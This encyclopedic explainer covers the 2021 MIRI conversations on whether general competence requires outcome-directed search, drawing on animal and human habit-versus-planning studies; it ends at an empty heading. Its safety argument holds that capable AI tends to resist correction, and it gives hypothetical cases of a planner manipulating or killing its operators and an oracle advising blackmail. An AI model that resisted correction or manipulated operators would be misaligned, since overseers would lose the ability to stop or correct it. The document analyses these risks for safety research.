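# Consequentialism in AI: does general competence require searching for actions by their outcomes?

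## The claim, where it came from and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, consequentialism means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. In ethics, it is the view that people ought to judge acts by their results, but here the term only describes how a person, an animal or a program chooses actions. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, argued that anything good at many kinds of hard problem gets its results by searching for actions that lead to them. Researchers still dispute this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that training an AI for competence tends to produce a system that steers towards outcomes in general and does not readily accept correction.

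In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that a human placed in two different environments gets food in both, though the movements of hands and legs may have little in common. He concluded that something inside a human must, whatever else it does, be in effect searching for muscle movements that lead to food.

### The conversations of 2021

The example comes from a series of Discord conversations that MIRI arranged between September and November 2021. MIRI published the logs, almost unedited, as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, and released the last of them on 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 newsletter* (2022). Yudkowsky argued for the claim. Soares moderated and wrote long notes where he thought a point had not come across. Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time the logs came out, questioned Yudkowsky on 5, 8 and 14 September and 4 October.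 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center mainly debated how fast AI would advance, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind returned to Ngo's questions in November. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, also took part.

The argument began with a practical question about how to align an arbitrarily capable AI, that is, get it to do what its makers intend. Ngo agreed that this looked very hard, but he hoped AI systems would do most of the work themselves before they became too dangerous. This would require an AI that understands the world better than people do but pursues few goals in it. So he asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He had in mind something like a contest in which one side sets theorems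 and the other learns to prove them, and he expected that the prover could go far beyond human level with no goals about the world outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove a single theorem mildly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns of proof and searching very deeply among them. Science worried him more, for three reasons. People have to read and judge the answers, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. And it may have to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another. Ngo answered that these were all matters of degree. He said that a file of particle collider results is very different from what a body sees and hears, and that an AI could perhaps solve scientific problems with hardly any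 notion of itself. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analyses data it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that runs experiments, but he saw no way to avert disaster with that ability alone.

This disagreement rested on another, about what such tasks have in common. Yudkowsky thought that people prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use to make handaxes and deal with one another, and that anyone who understood this equipment would expect skill at proofs to carry over to the other tasks. He spoke of "deep problem-solving patterns". Ngo suspected that people are biased toward treating the various human abilities as one thing as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky granted that this happens, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see can also hear.

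Yudkowsky found the pattern hard to convey, and said that seeing it might require homework exercises that he had not managed to devise. He and Ngo returned to it on 14 September, when Yudkowsky offered "navigating a path through time" as plainer wording. MIRI's index to the series describes consequentialism as a process that searches paths through time and outputs the ones that score high, though the exact meaning of the word also came into dispute.

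### Terms from machine learning

Most of the AI systems at issue are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by gradient descent. They compute a single number, the loss, that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. They then calculate which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat the process many times. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve problems, so much of the debate is about which methods gradient descent is likely to find.

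A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The participants used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as their example. Ngo took it as some evidence that a system can do a range of reasoning tasks while barely pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers would not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

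In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from what the system observes to what it does, however the system computes it. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopaedia Yudkowsky helped to found, uses the example of Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. A program that has learned Pong may contain nothing that predicts what would happen if the paddle moved to a given spot. It may only use stored responses, repeating moves that led to winning before. A program that can make the prediction has a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict what would follow from different actions.

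A system with a world model can carry out an outcome-directed search. It considers possible actions or plans, predicts their results, scores those results and outputs an action or plan whose results score high. A chess program that looks many moves ahead does this, but only for the board. People do it across many fields at once. Arbital gives the example of someone who makes a chess move to win a game, in order to win a tournament, collect the prize money, rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

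Backchaining is planning that starts from the wanted result and works back to an action available now. A reader's comment on the first Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript traces this sense of the word "consequentialism" to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which illustrates backchaining with an experiment. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes leads to nothing. The animal has to choose between two keys, one for each series, and it can choose well only by tracing the boxes back from the food. Chimpanzees can learn to do this, and Yudkowsky knew of no species outside the primates that could.

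Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its makers stop, change or retrain it. MIRI's standard exercise concerns a shutdown button. A corrigible system neither prevents its makers from pressing the button nor manoeuvres them into pressing it.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky gave his argument piecemeal, in answers to Ngo. Shah drafted a summary of it for his newsletter, and the draft appears with comments in the conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. The summary has four steps, beginning with the building of AGI and ending with human extinction. The part about how capable systems work rests on five premises.

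1. Hard problems share the structure of finding inputs whose results score high. Write x for the input, f for whatever turns inputs into results, and s for the scoring of results; the problem is then to find an x for which s(f(x)) is high. For the hungry human, x is a sequence of muscle movements, f is the body and its surroundings, and s measures the food at the end. For a mathematician, x is a list of steps, and it scores high if the steps are valid and arrive at the theorem.

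2. Being good at many such problems requires a world model and search over it. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can call for complicated actions. Yudkowsky compared a general intelligence with a book of regulations, each of the form "if you observe this, do that". To work as well as a mind that models the situation and does its own searching, the book would need more rules than anyone could physically handle.

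3. Training for competence finds that general pattern before it finds many separate skills. Gradient descent is itself a kind of search, through the possible settings of a network's parameters. A hard problem breaks up into many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expected most ways of searching to come upon one set of patterns that serves for all of them sooner than a separate solution for each.

4. The pattern, once present, is not confined to the task on which the system trained. Yudkowsky's comparison is with cars. Someone who trains a system to drive red cars very well gets a system that could drive blue cars too, wanted or not, because the two tasks have too much in common. The system need never have driven a blue car for this to hold.

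5. Accepting correction runs against the pattern. Soares likened a plan that reliably reaches a distant target to a laser beam that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it meets mirrors, and the makers' attempts to stop or redirect the plan are more fog and more mirrors.

A reader can accept some of these five premises and reject others, as the participants did. Ngo agreed that reality is complicated and that consequentialism is valuable for that reason. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about premises 3 and 4, since he thought that training could make an AI very good at science well before it had the large-scale motives, or the ability to pursue them over long periods, that make an agent dangerous. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky more than Ngo did. He accepted that plans with a very large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning and that people will end up building systems that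 produce them. But the premises don't specify which outcome the search will aim at, and Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that it would be good enough to avoid a catastrophe without much special effort.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens by default with methods that grow out of present machine learning, not about what is necessary for every possible mind. He told Ngo that people can in principle build a driver of red cars that is totally incapable of driving blue ones, but that gradient descent is liable to stumble first on one that can drive both. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, they could even build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. In Ngo's summary, the search process was "so general" that "it'll be very hard to" constrain it. Yudkowsky added "by default" and changed "it'll be very hard to" to "I don't currently see how to". On 14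 September, when the two discussed what his view predicts, he said that "by default, usually, roughly", a network trained to the point of solving many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible paths to them, and to allocate limited resources by multiplying the two.

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to call any one point his main idea. This request appears at the start of the first transcript, with suggested replacements such as "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that each person he talks to gets stuck on a different point, and the conversation stays there. In earlier years people got stuck on whether superintelligence was possible at all. By 2021 they were stuck on consequentialism, which, according to Soares, Yudkowsky regarded as closer to an obvious background fact. Refuting the five premises would therefore not answer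 his other reasons for pessimism. When Shah's draft still called the premises part of Yudkowsky's "main argument", Yudkowsky objected again and proposed "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo".

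## What hard problems are said to have in common

According to the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument, getting food and proving a theorem are both searches for an input whose result scores high.

### Finding a high-scoring input

Let X be the set of actions or plans open to a solver. The world is uncertain, so a plan x usually leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. Write P(o | x) for the probability of outcome o if the solver carries out x, and s(o) for a score that measures how well o meets the purpose. The expected score of x is

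V(x) = Σ P(o | x) · s(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. To solve the problem is to find an x for which V(x) is high, though it need not be the highest.

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon, and s is 1 if it arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. A van would arrive in time with probability 0.6 and a bicycle with probability 0.9. These probabilities are the values of V for the two options, so the courier should cycle. For a proof, every probability is 0 or 1 because logic involves no chance.

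The courier has only two plans to compare. Problems become hard when X is huge and good plans are rare in it. If a fraction p of the plans score high, a random guess succeeds with probability p, and a search needs log₂(1/p) bits of selection, meaning it must halve the field that many times. If one plan in a hundred is good, finding it takes about 7 halvings.

Brains also do things that don't obviously fit the formula. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Ngo said he would call the work of the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in, pattern recognition. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it is no coincidence that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. The formula also doesn't specify a method. A solver may compare plans one by one, find a good one by luck, or repeat a habit shaped by past success.

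### Backchaining

When X is large, checking every item in it is infeasible, and backchaining is one way to avoid doing so. An example is the theorem that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. For instance, 7² = 49 = 6 × 8 + 1.

1. The wanted result is that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n.
2. An odd number has the form 2m + 1, which makes n² − 1 equal to 4m(m + 1). It would be enough if m(m + 1) were always even. This is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one.
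3. The numbers m and m + 1 are neighbours. It would be enough if one of any two neighbouring whole numbers were even.
4. That is already known. The prover stops here and writes the steps down in the opposite order.

Now suppose that a rural clinic has to have usable vaccine on Friday.

1. The wanted result is vaccine that is still good on Friday. A delivery is due on Thursday.
2. It would be enough if the clinic's refrigerator were cold by then. The power is out, but the clinic owns a generator.
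3. It would be enough if the generator had fuel.
4. The depot sells fuel today. Someone can drive there now, and the clinic carries out the steps in the opposite order.

In both cases the solver comes to want something, an even product or a can of fuel, only because of what it leads to. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he told Ngo that human mathematics is very much about goals, since people want to prove subtheorems on the way to theorems. But the depot may turn out to be closed, and then someone at the clinic has to work back again from a new situation, which is a difficulty the mathematician doesn't face.

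*Human Problem Solving*, a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, presents this idea as a method for problems of any kind. The work behind the book dates to the late 1950s and 1960s, according to *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, a chapter of an open textbook. Newell and Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver, which compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule did not yet apply, the program set a subgoal of making it apply. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run on a formula of logic. The program drops one subgoal because it is no easier than an earlier one. Later it reaches "(P or Q) and R", finds that the left part differs from the target, applies a rule that swaps P and Q, and stops when the formulas are identical.

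One procedure can therefore serve in several fields, but the programmers had to supply the permitted moves for each field and know which differences each move removes. A person who can find lemmas may not know where to buy fuel. The common form is thus compatible with Ngo's hope for a system that is excellent in one field and poor in others, so any case against such a system has to come from the later premises. Yudkowsky himself thought it plausible that a network like GPT-3, inside an outer search program like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, could be superhuman at formal proofs without being able to reflect on itself.

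### Rule books and planners

Ngo had suggested that minds quite naturally work by something like deontology, meaning rules about what to do. Yudkowsky replied by asking why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The goal "keep the family fed" is short, but what a hunter-gatherer must do to meet it on a given day depends on the season, the tracks on the ground and what happened at the river the day before.

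A small case shows how fast a complete rule book grows. Suppose that an agent takes 10 actions in a row, and that after each action it makes one of 4 possible observations. The book has to contain an instruction for every history the agent might have behind it. The first action needs 1 entry, the second needs 4, the third 16, and the tenth 4⁹ = 262,144. Altogether that is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = (4¹⁰ − 1) / 3 = 349,525 entries.

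A book covering a sequence of 20 actions would need about 367 billion entries. Somebody also has to work out what to write in each entry. Even with only two possible actions at each point, the number of different books with 349,525 entries has more than 100,000 digits.

A planner stores a goal and a model that gives the probability of each observation after each action. It encounters only one history, so it makes 10 decisions and never has to settle what it would have done in the other histories, but it needs computation to make those decisions. A planner that looked all the way ahead before its first move would face the same branching tree, and practical planners examine only part of it. Such planning is its own field of AI research. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to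 choosing the best actions when the agent can observe only part of the situation.

The count includes a separate entry for every history, but many good policies are far more compact. If the right action depends only on the latest observation, the book needs only 5 entries, one for the start and one for each observation. A thermostat keeps a room warm as the weather changes with just two rules. The figure of 349,525 therefore supports Yudkowsky's case for planners only in tasks where the right action depends on the history in ways that no short rule captures. The LessWrong user dxu includes this condition in *dxu's shortform*, saying that goal-oriented reasoners arise precisely where simple heuristics are not enough. As the shortest route to a result gets longer, the number of possible routes grows, and it becomes hard to say anything useful about the good ones except where they end.

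Yudkowsky argued that people write regulations because they don't trust an official to reason honestly about the goal, so they do the reasoning about outcomes themselves and hand over only the instructions. Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, defended rules on the grounds that agents that follow them are easier to reason about and so easier to trust. He thought people were right to accept the "competence tax" that comes with them. Tallinn thus conceded Yudkowsky's point about performance, as did Ngo, who still questioned only whether a high-level goal such as obedience is any less natural for a mind than one such as making paperclips.

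### Plans that contain the planner

People might get the benefit of a planner without letting it act by asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to write out a complete plan that they could read before deciding what to do. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, recounts a conversation about such an oracle with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Soares replied with a comment arguing that the complete plan would often be impossible to write.

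Soares's example is biological research. A plan that replaces the researcher, rather than including one, has to specify which experiment follows each possible result of the one before, and the tree of possibilities soon becomes too large for any memory to hold. Soares thought that time would be a problem even with unlimited memory, because the right response to a surprising result is often to think it over and reorganise one's concepts. Whoever writes the full plan has to do that thinking in advance for every possible result, including those that never occur, and work out what the laws of nature would be in each case. Soares describes reasoners as "a way of compressing plans" because the instruction "Do some science and digest the actual results" is much shorter than the full plan, though it needs someone who can follow it.

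He concluded that one of four things can happen when an oracle is asked a hard enough question. It may find no plan, or run out of memory and time, and in either case it is of no use. It may give a plan that includes running a reasoner in real time, and people then have to align that reasoner. Or it may ask for observations as they come in and return one action at a time, in which case the oracle is itself the acting planner, and people will by default be unable to interpret its actions.

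How far plans can be compressed without a reasoner is an open question, which commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* discussed using chess. Soares had said that not even a chess program could announce all its moves before the game. Richard Korzekwa wondered whether instructions of readable length might still let a weak player beat one particular expert once. Rafael Harth suggested lines of play that leave the opponent little choice, and asked whether a book of them could defeat Magnus Carlsen. Martin Randall pointed to the length of the lines. Even if each of Carlsen's replies is 98% predictable, he would follow a 40-move line to the end with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Harth gave up on forcing lines, but still thought it possible that a perfect book could teach chess far better than present ones do.

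Soares granted that chess plans might be compressed without a full reasoner, and that intermediate degrees of compression exist. He had also noted that a plan for curing cancer might not need to include a reasoner, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough. His argument is strong for research that keeps changing the researcher's concepts, but much weaker for problems that can be solved by running a long list of tests fixed in advance.

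### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky wanted people to consider what a search brings about separately from the mind that does the searching. He had described a device for this, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and flips a coin will see heads, because the machine resets time whenever the coin lands tails.

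The user can also give each outcome o its own reset probability r(o). The chance of ending up with o is then proportional to P(o) · (1 − r(o)), where P(o) is the probability of o without resets. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds for a fair coin change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The factor 1 − r(o) corresponds to the score in the formula for search.

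In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while his mother is trapped inside. He identifies her to the machine with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If he kept adding exceptions, the wish would become a giant table of his judgments on every possible course of events, much like the rule book but listing scores instead of actions.

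The story is about how much information human values contain. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said that its example is not an AI and that he never meant it to show that a superintelligence could not understand what people value. In the 2021 conversations he used the same kind of machine to make a different point. He asked listeners to imagine a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If some output starts a chain of events that kills the programmers and fills the world with paperclips, it does so whether a mind, a time machine or an accident produces it. He told Ngo that the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all".

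Soares used a business plan as an example. Most start-up plans fail. A plan that succeeded almost every time, whoever followed it and whatever competitors did, would have to include ways to notice and correct problems, perhaps even methods for finding and exploiting a rival's weaknesses. Such a plan would be alarming even if nothing with goals had written it. He thought a plan from GPT-3 would be harmless because it would not work.

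### From plans that succeed to solvers that find them

All this is about which plans would succeed, but Yudkowsky needs a conclusion about which plans a real system will produce, and that takes a further step. In Raemon's account, Wentworth asks people to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work include acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them. The list is therefore full of dangerous plans before anyone has chosen one.

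But no practical solver draws at random from the list of all plans. Let q(x) be the probability that a solver proposes plan x, and suppose it outputs the first proposal whose expected score reaches some threshold t. Among the plans that reach t, the chance of getting x is proportional to q(x). Facts about the world determine V(x), but q(x) depends on how the solver came about and what it can represent. The inference from "most plans that work are dangerous" to "the solver will produce a dangerous plan" therefore holds only if q is spread roughly evenly over the list, or if t is so high that hardly any safe plan reaches it.

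Even the Outcome Pump has a q, which is the ordinary probability of each outcome. Suppose a fire crew has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in a million chance of exploding and throwing her out. If the user asks only that she be outside, the rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the score for distance weights it more than 100,000 times as heavily as the rescue. So the engine does matter, until the demand for a high score outweighs everything else about it.

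Ngo's position was close to this. He accepted that one has to reason about extremely advanced systems mainly from the work to be done. He asked about systems that can plan and do research somewhat beyond human ability, and whether training could lead them to spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

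People could also try to change what a solver proposes by judging its plans. Wentworth expected good plans to be so rare that this would be very hard. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that rarity matters much. If 1% of plans are good, finding one takes about 7 bits of selection. If one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33, which present methods could supply once they have a way to tell good plans from bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that if judging a plan takes ten hours of thought, judging a hundred million takes about 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that people don't have to wait for a perfect plan to appear. They had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by saying which of two attempts looked more like one, and plans can also be improved by comparison. This answers the objection about time, but it assumes that people can tell which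 of two plans is better, and Raemon had asked whether they can tell unfriendly plans from the rest at all.

A more reliable way to avoid dangerous plans is to leave them out of X, the set of plans being searched, as chess programs do. Ngo observed that Wentworth's argument has the same structure if "win a chess game against a grandmaster" replaces "cure cancer", and there it plainly fails. Chess programs look ahead, score positions and beat every human player, but their plans contain only legal moves, so they can't harm anyone. With a wider set of plans, the same goal can lead to a harmful one. Randall imagined an oracle that maximizes the chance of winning and advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his affair is about to come out and deliberately loses.

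The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that capable systems would tend towards the wider set, as people do. For example, someone who has to win at chess by any means gets a strong chess program instead of studying the game. Ngo agreed that a highly capable agent would behave badly when given almost any task, but he thought this was very little evidence on his own question, which was how agentic the first system able to do a given task has to be.

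Garrett Baker, another commenter, said chess is safe because the designers can describe the program's whole environment and say exactly what counts as success there, and because the program has no way to infer that a wider world exists. He allowed that cancer might also have such an environment, simple enough for a specialised system with a completely specified goal. Such an environment is harder to imagine for running a company against determined competitors, where a good plan has to account for what people know, what they want and how they will respond.

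## Planning, stored responses and the mixtures between them

Someone who finds the kitchen in the dark may be picturing the layout of the house, or may turn left at the end of the bed because that has always worked. According to the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument, competence at many hard problems requires a world model and search over it. So it matters how far stored responses can go without either, and how an observer could tell them from planning.

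### One maze and three robots

Suppose three robots learn the same maze. From their starting junction, the left corridor leads to a charger in 6 steps and the right corridor in 10. After enough practice, all three take the left corridor, and a spectator can't tell them apart.

The first robot searches explicitly when it has to choose. It traces each route on a map to its end and takes the shortest. The second has a learned value estimate for every square, which is the number of steps it expects remain to the charger. The estimate is 6 at the junction, 5 on the first square to the left and 9 on the first square to the right. The robot moves to whichever neighbouring square has the lowest estimate and looks no further ahead. The third has a stored action for each square, "left" at the junction and "straight on" after that.

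Now someone puts a wall across the left-hand corridor just beyond its fourth square. The robots can't detect it from the junction, so on the next run all three turn left and meet the wall after 4 steps. The first robot deletes the passage from its map, plans again, goes back and takes the other corridor, arriving after 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 steps. The third robot has only the entry "straight on" stored for that square, so it pushes against the wall until further learning changes the entry.

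The second robot's path depends on how it corrects its estimates. Suppose that before each move it replaces the number for its own square with one more than the lowest number next to it, and that it breaks ties by moving away from the wall. It returns to the junction, but by then the number on the left is 7 and the number on the right is still 9, so it turns round and visits the wall again. When it reaches the junction for the second time, both numbers are 9. It then takes the right-hand corridor and arrives after 26 steps.

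The other change leaves the corridors open and moves the charger to a spot 5 steps along the right-hand corridor. Before the run, someone places each robot at the new spot for a moment. The first robot marks the charger's new position on its map and drives there in 5 steps. The second may correct its number for that one square, but the numbers beside the junction are still 5 and 9, so it turns left. The third also turns left, and both reach the place where the charger used to be. Without any sign of the move, the first robot would have gone there too.

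So success in a familiar maze reveals little about how the system chooses its actions. The first run after the maze changes is more informative, as long as information about the change was available to the system and its practice didn't cover that change.

### Selection, control and the price of an answer

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, divides what people call optimisation into two clusters. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, scores it and tries another, and only the final choice counts. In control, a system follows a single path and every move counts. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile. The first robot does both, since it selects among routes on its map and then has one real run to reach the charger. Its search can be only as good as the map, which is why it drove into the wall with the others.

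The difference affects measurement. With selection, the alternatives are explicit, so an observer can work out how rare the chosen item was among them. A controller never tries the alternatives, so the observer has to imagine what else it might have done.

Demski thinks the best way we know to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in chess programs. Yet plants achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent internal representation of a target. A controller that does no searching can also be the product of an earlier search. Engineers train a robot's controller on many simulated attempts, and plants evolved by natural selection among a great many variants.

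Beren Millidge describes a similar division by its costs in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*. Write c for the situation and V(x, c) for the expected score of plan x in that situation. Direct optimisation computes the answer afresh each time:

x\*(c) = the x for which V(x, c) is highest.

Amortised optimisation starts from a collection of situations c paired with good answers x\*(c). Training looks for the parameters φ of a function f that minimise the average loss, E[L(x\*(c), f_φ(c))], where L measures how far the function's answer is from the good one. After training, f_φ(c) gives an answer in one pass. The method is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over many problems. If a search takes 1,000 units of computation per problem, training takes a million and a lookup takes 1, then after about a thousand problems the trained function has used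 less computation in total than searching would have.

A reader's comment on Millidge's post gives an example from language models. Developers with a reward model, a network that scores answers, can have a language model write many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. They can also train the language model on those scores until it writes high-scoring answers at the first attempt. The second method moves the extra computation from each question to training.

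With unlimited computation, direct optimisation would find the best answer, but an amortised system would find only the best guess that its data support. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, whereas a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. Hybrids can overcome some of this limitation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is built around a search that uses learned estimates to suggest moves and judge positions. Millidge thought, with a good deal of uncertainty, that near-term AGI would instead be a hybrid built mainly on amortised parts. Other readers objected that a trained function might contain a search of its own, which only an examination of the network's internals could settle.

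### Tests on rats and people

Psychologists had long before devised a version of the maze test in which they spoil the reward instead of moving it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what the rats did. They then taught one group to dislike the food from the lever, and a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

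The lever had to deliver no food during the test, because otherwise a rat with only a stored response could have learned then that pressing now led to food it disliked. Even with no food coming, the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. They had never pressed for food they disliked, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that they now dislike it. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the result.

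Other rats fail this test. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats learned which of two levers to press for food pellets when they received each signal. The researchers then gave some of the rats lithium chloride, which causes illness, until they ate far fewer of the pellets. While pressing produced no pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats that had received harmless salt injections. Once the pellets returned, they pressed less. Like the second and third robots, they corrected themselves only after acting and experiencing the result.

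On the usual account, summarised in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action's expected outcome controls it at first, but practice strengthens the link between situation and response until that link takes over. How this happens is still not fully understood, according to *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*. The resulting responses need not be crude. Drummond and Niv (2024) observe that someone walking home out of habit turns left at the correct intersection, but may head for the old address after moving house.

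A short sequence of actions can mix planning with stored responses. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, for sugar water. Half the rats had to press the lever first. The researchers then made some of the rats ill straight after a session and others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without reward the next day, the rats that had been made ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, all the rats were made ill, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it reduced the first action but not the second. So even a rat that acts to get an outcome may be using a stored score for that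 outcome, which stays out of date until the rat tastes it again.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats this kind of test with people on every trial. Seventeen volunteers made 201 pairs of choices each. The first choice was between two Tibetan characters. One led to a pink screen, say, 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse. On the second screen the person chose again and either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each second-stage option drifted slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

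The informative trials are the ones where a rare transition ends in a win. Suppose that someone picks character A, which usually leads to pink, lands on blue and wins. A learner that simply repeats what paid off will choose A again. For a planner, let both screens have had an estimated value of 0.5, and let the win raise blue to 0.6. Then

- A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

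and the planner switches to B, although it was A that had just led to a win.

The volunteers combined planning and repetition. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but did so less after a rare transition than repetition alone would predict. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed a clear effect of reward and 10 showed a clear effect of planning, including 7 who showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the value of a choice is w times the planner's estimate plus (1 − w) times the repeater's. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the volunteers fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

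The 39% figure is not necessarily a fixed feature of human nature. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and that a later version rewards planning more. Kool et al. (2018) review work that treats the choice between habit and planning as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, in which case the weight would depend on the stakes.

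In brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from reward, followed both the repeater's and the planner's estimates, in proportions that matched the volunteers' choices. They had expected it to follow only the repeater's. They suggested that a planner might train the habit system, which would store the actions that planning favoured and later produce them without planning. A stored response could then result from earlier planning as well as from a history of rewards.

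Planning and habit can also be mixed without a weighted sum. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the idea that a goal-directed process chooses among single actions and whole habitual sequences. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, who decides to make tea and then handles the teabag, hot water and pouring automatically.

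### The cat

After Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex mainly recognises things, Ngo asked whether animals other than humans search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky replied that a cat's cerebellum and motor cortex have to find movements that catch a mouse. Ngo wondered whether the motor cortex was doing the visual cortex's job in reverse, turning a signal such as "grab that cup" into the firing of motor neurons, in which case the consequentialism would lie somewhere between the two cortices. Yudkowsky preferred to talk about the whole cat, and warned that a person could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and not find it.

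As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans across many fields. Instead, a cat that misses a mouse may get "little bits and pieces of catbrain adjusted all over", and it looks those bits up later. None of these lookups has to involve a search. They all point towards catching the mouse because the bits were adjusted when the cat missed mice. By the same reasoning, he said, if failures to catch mice don't adjust the visual cortex, it isn't part of that loop of failure and adjustment.

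Yudkowsky thus concedes that there may be no search inside a competent animal at any given moment, so the second premise can't be a claim about every competent system's inner workings. He still claims that a process aimed at an outcome shaped the parts, and that this is why they work together. On this account, a cat can be consequentialist in a behavioural sense, because it ends up with the mouse from many starting points, without being consequentialist in the structural sense of predicting, scoring and selecting outcomes internally.

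But the third robot's entries also all pointed to the charger, for the same kind of reason, and they pointed to its old location. Correction by results fits responses to the situations where it happened and to similar ones. A cat does well in a new barn because the mice there run much as they did in the old one. If they run differently, further failures will adjust the cat, so a cat that keeps learning does steer towards mice in new surroundings, but slowly and after missing many. The systems that worry Yudkowsky solve novel problems, for which there are no past failures to learn from. He said that humans also use such lookups but do more explicit search, and that this is partly why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

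### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

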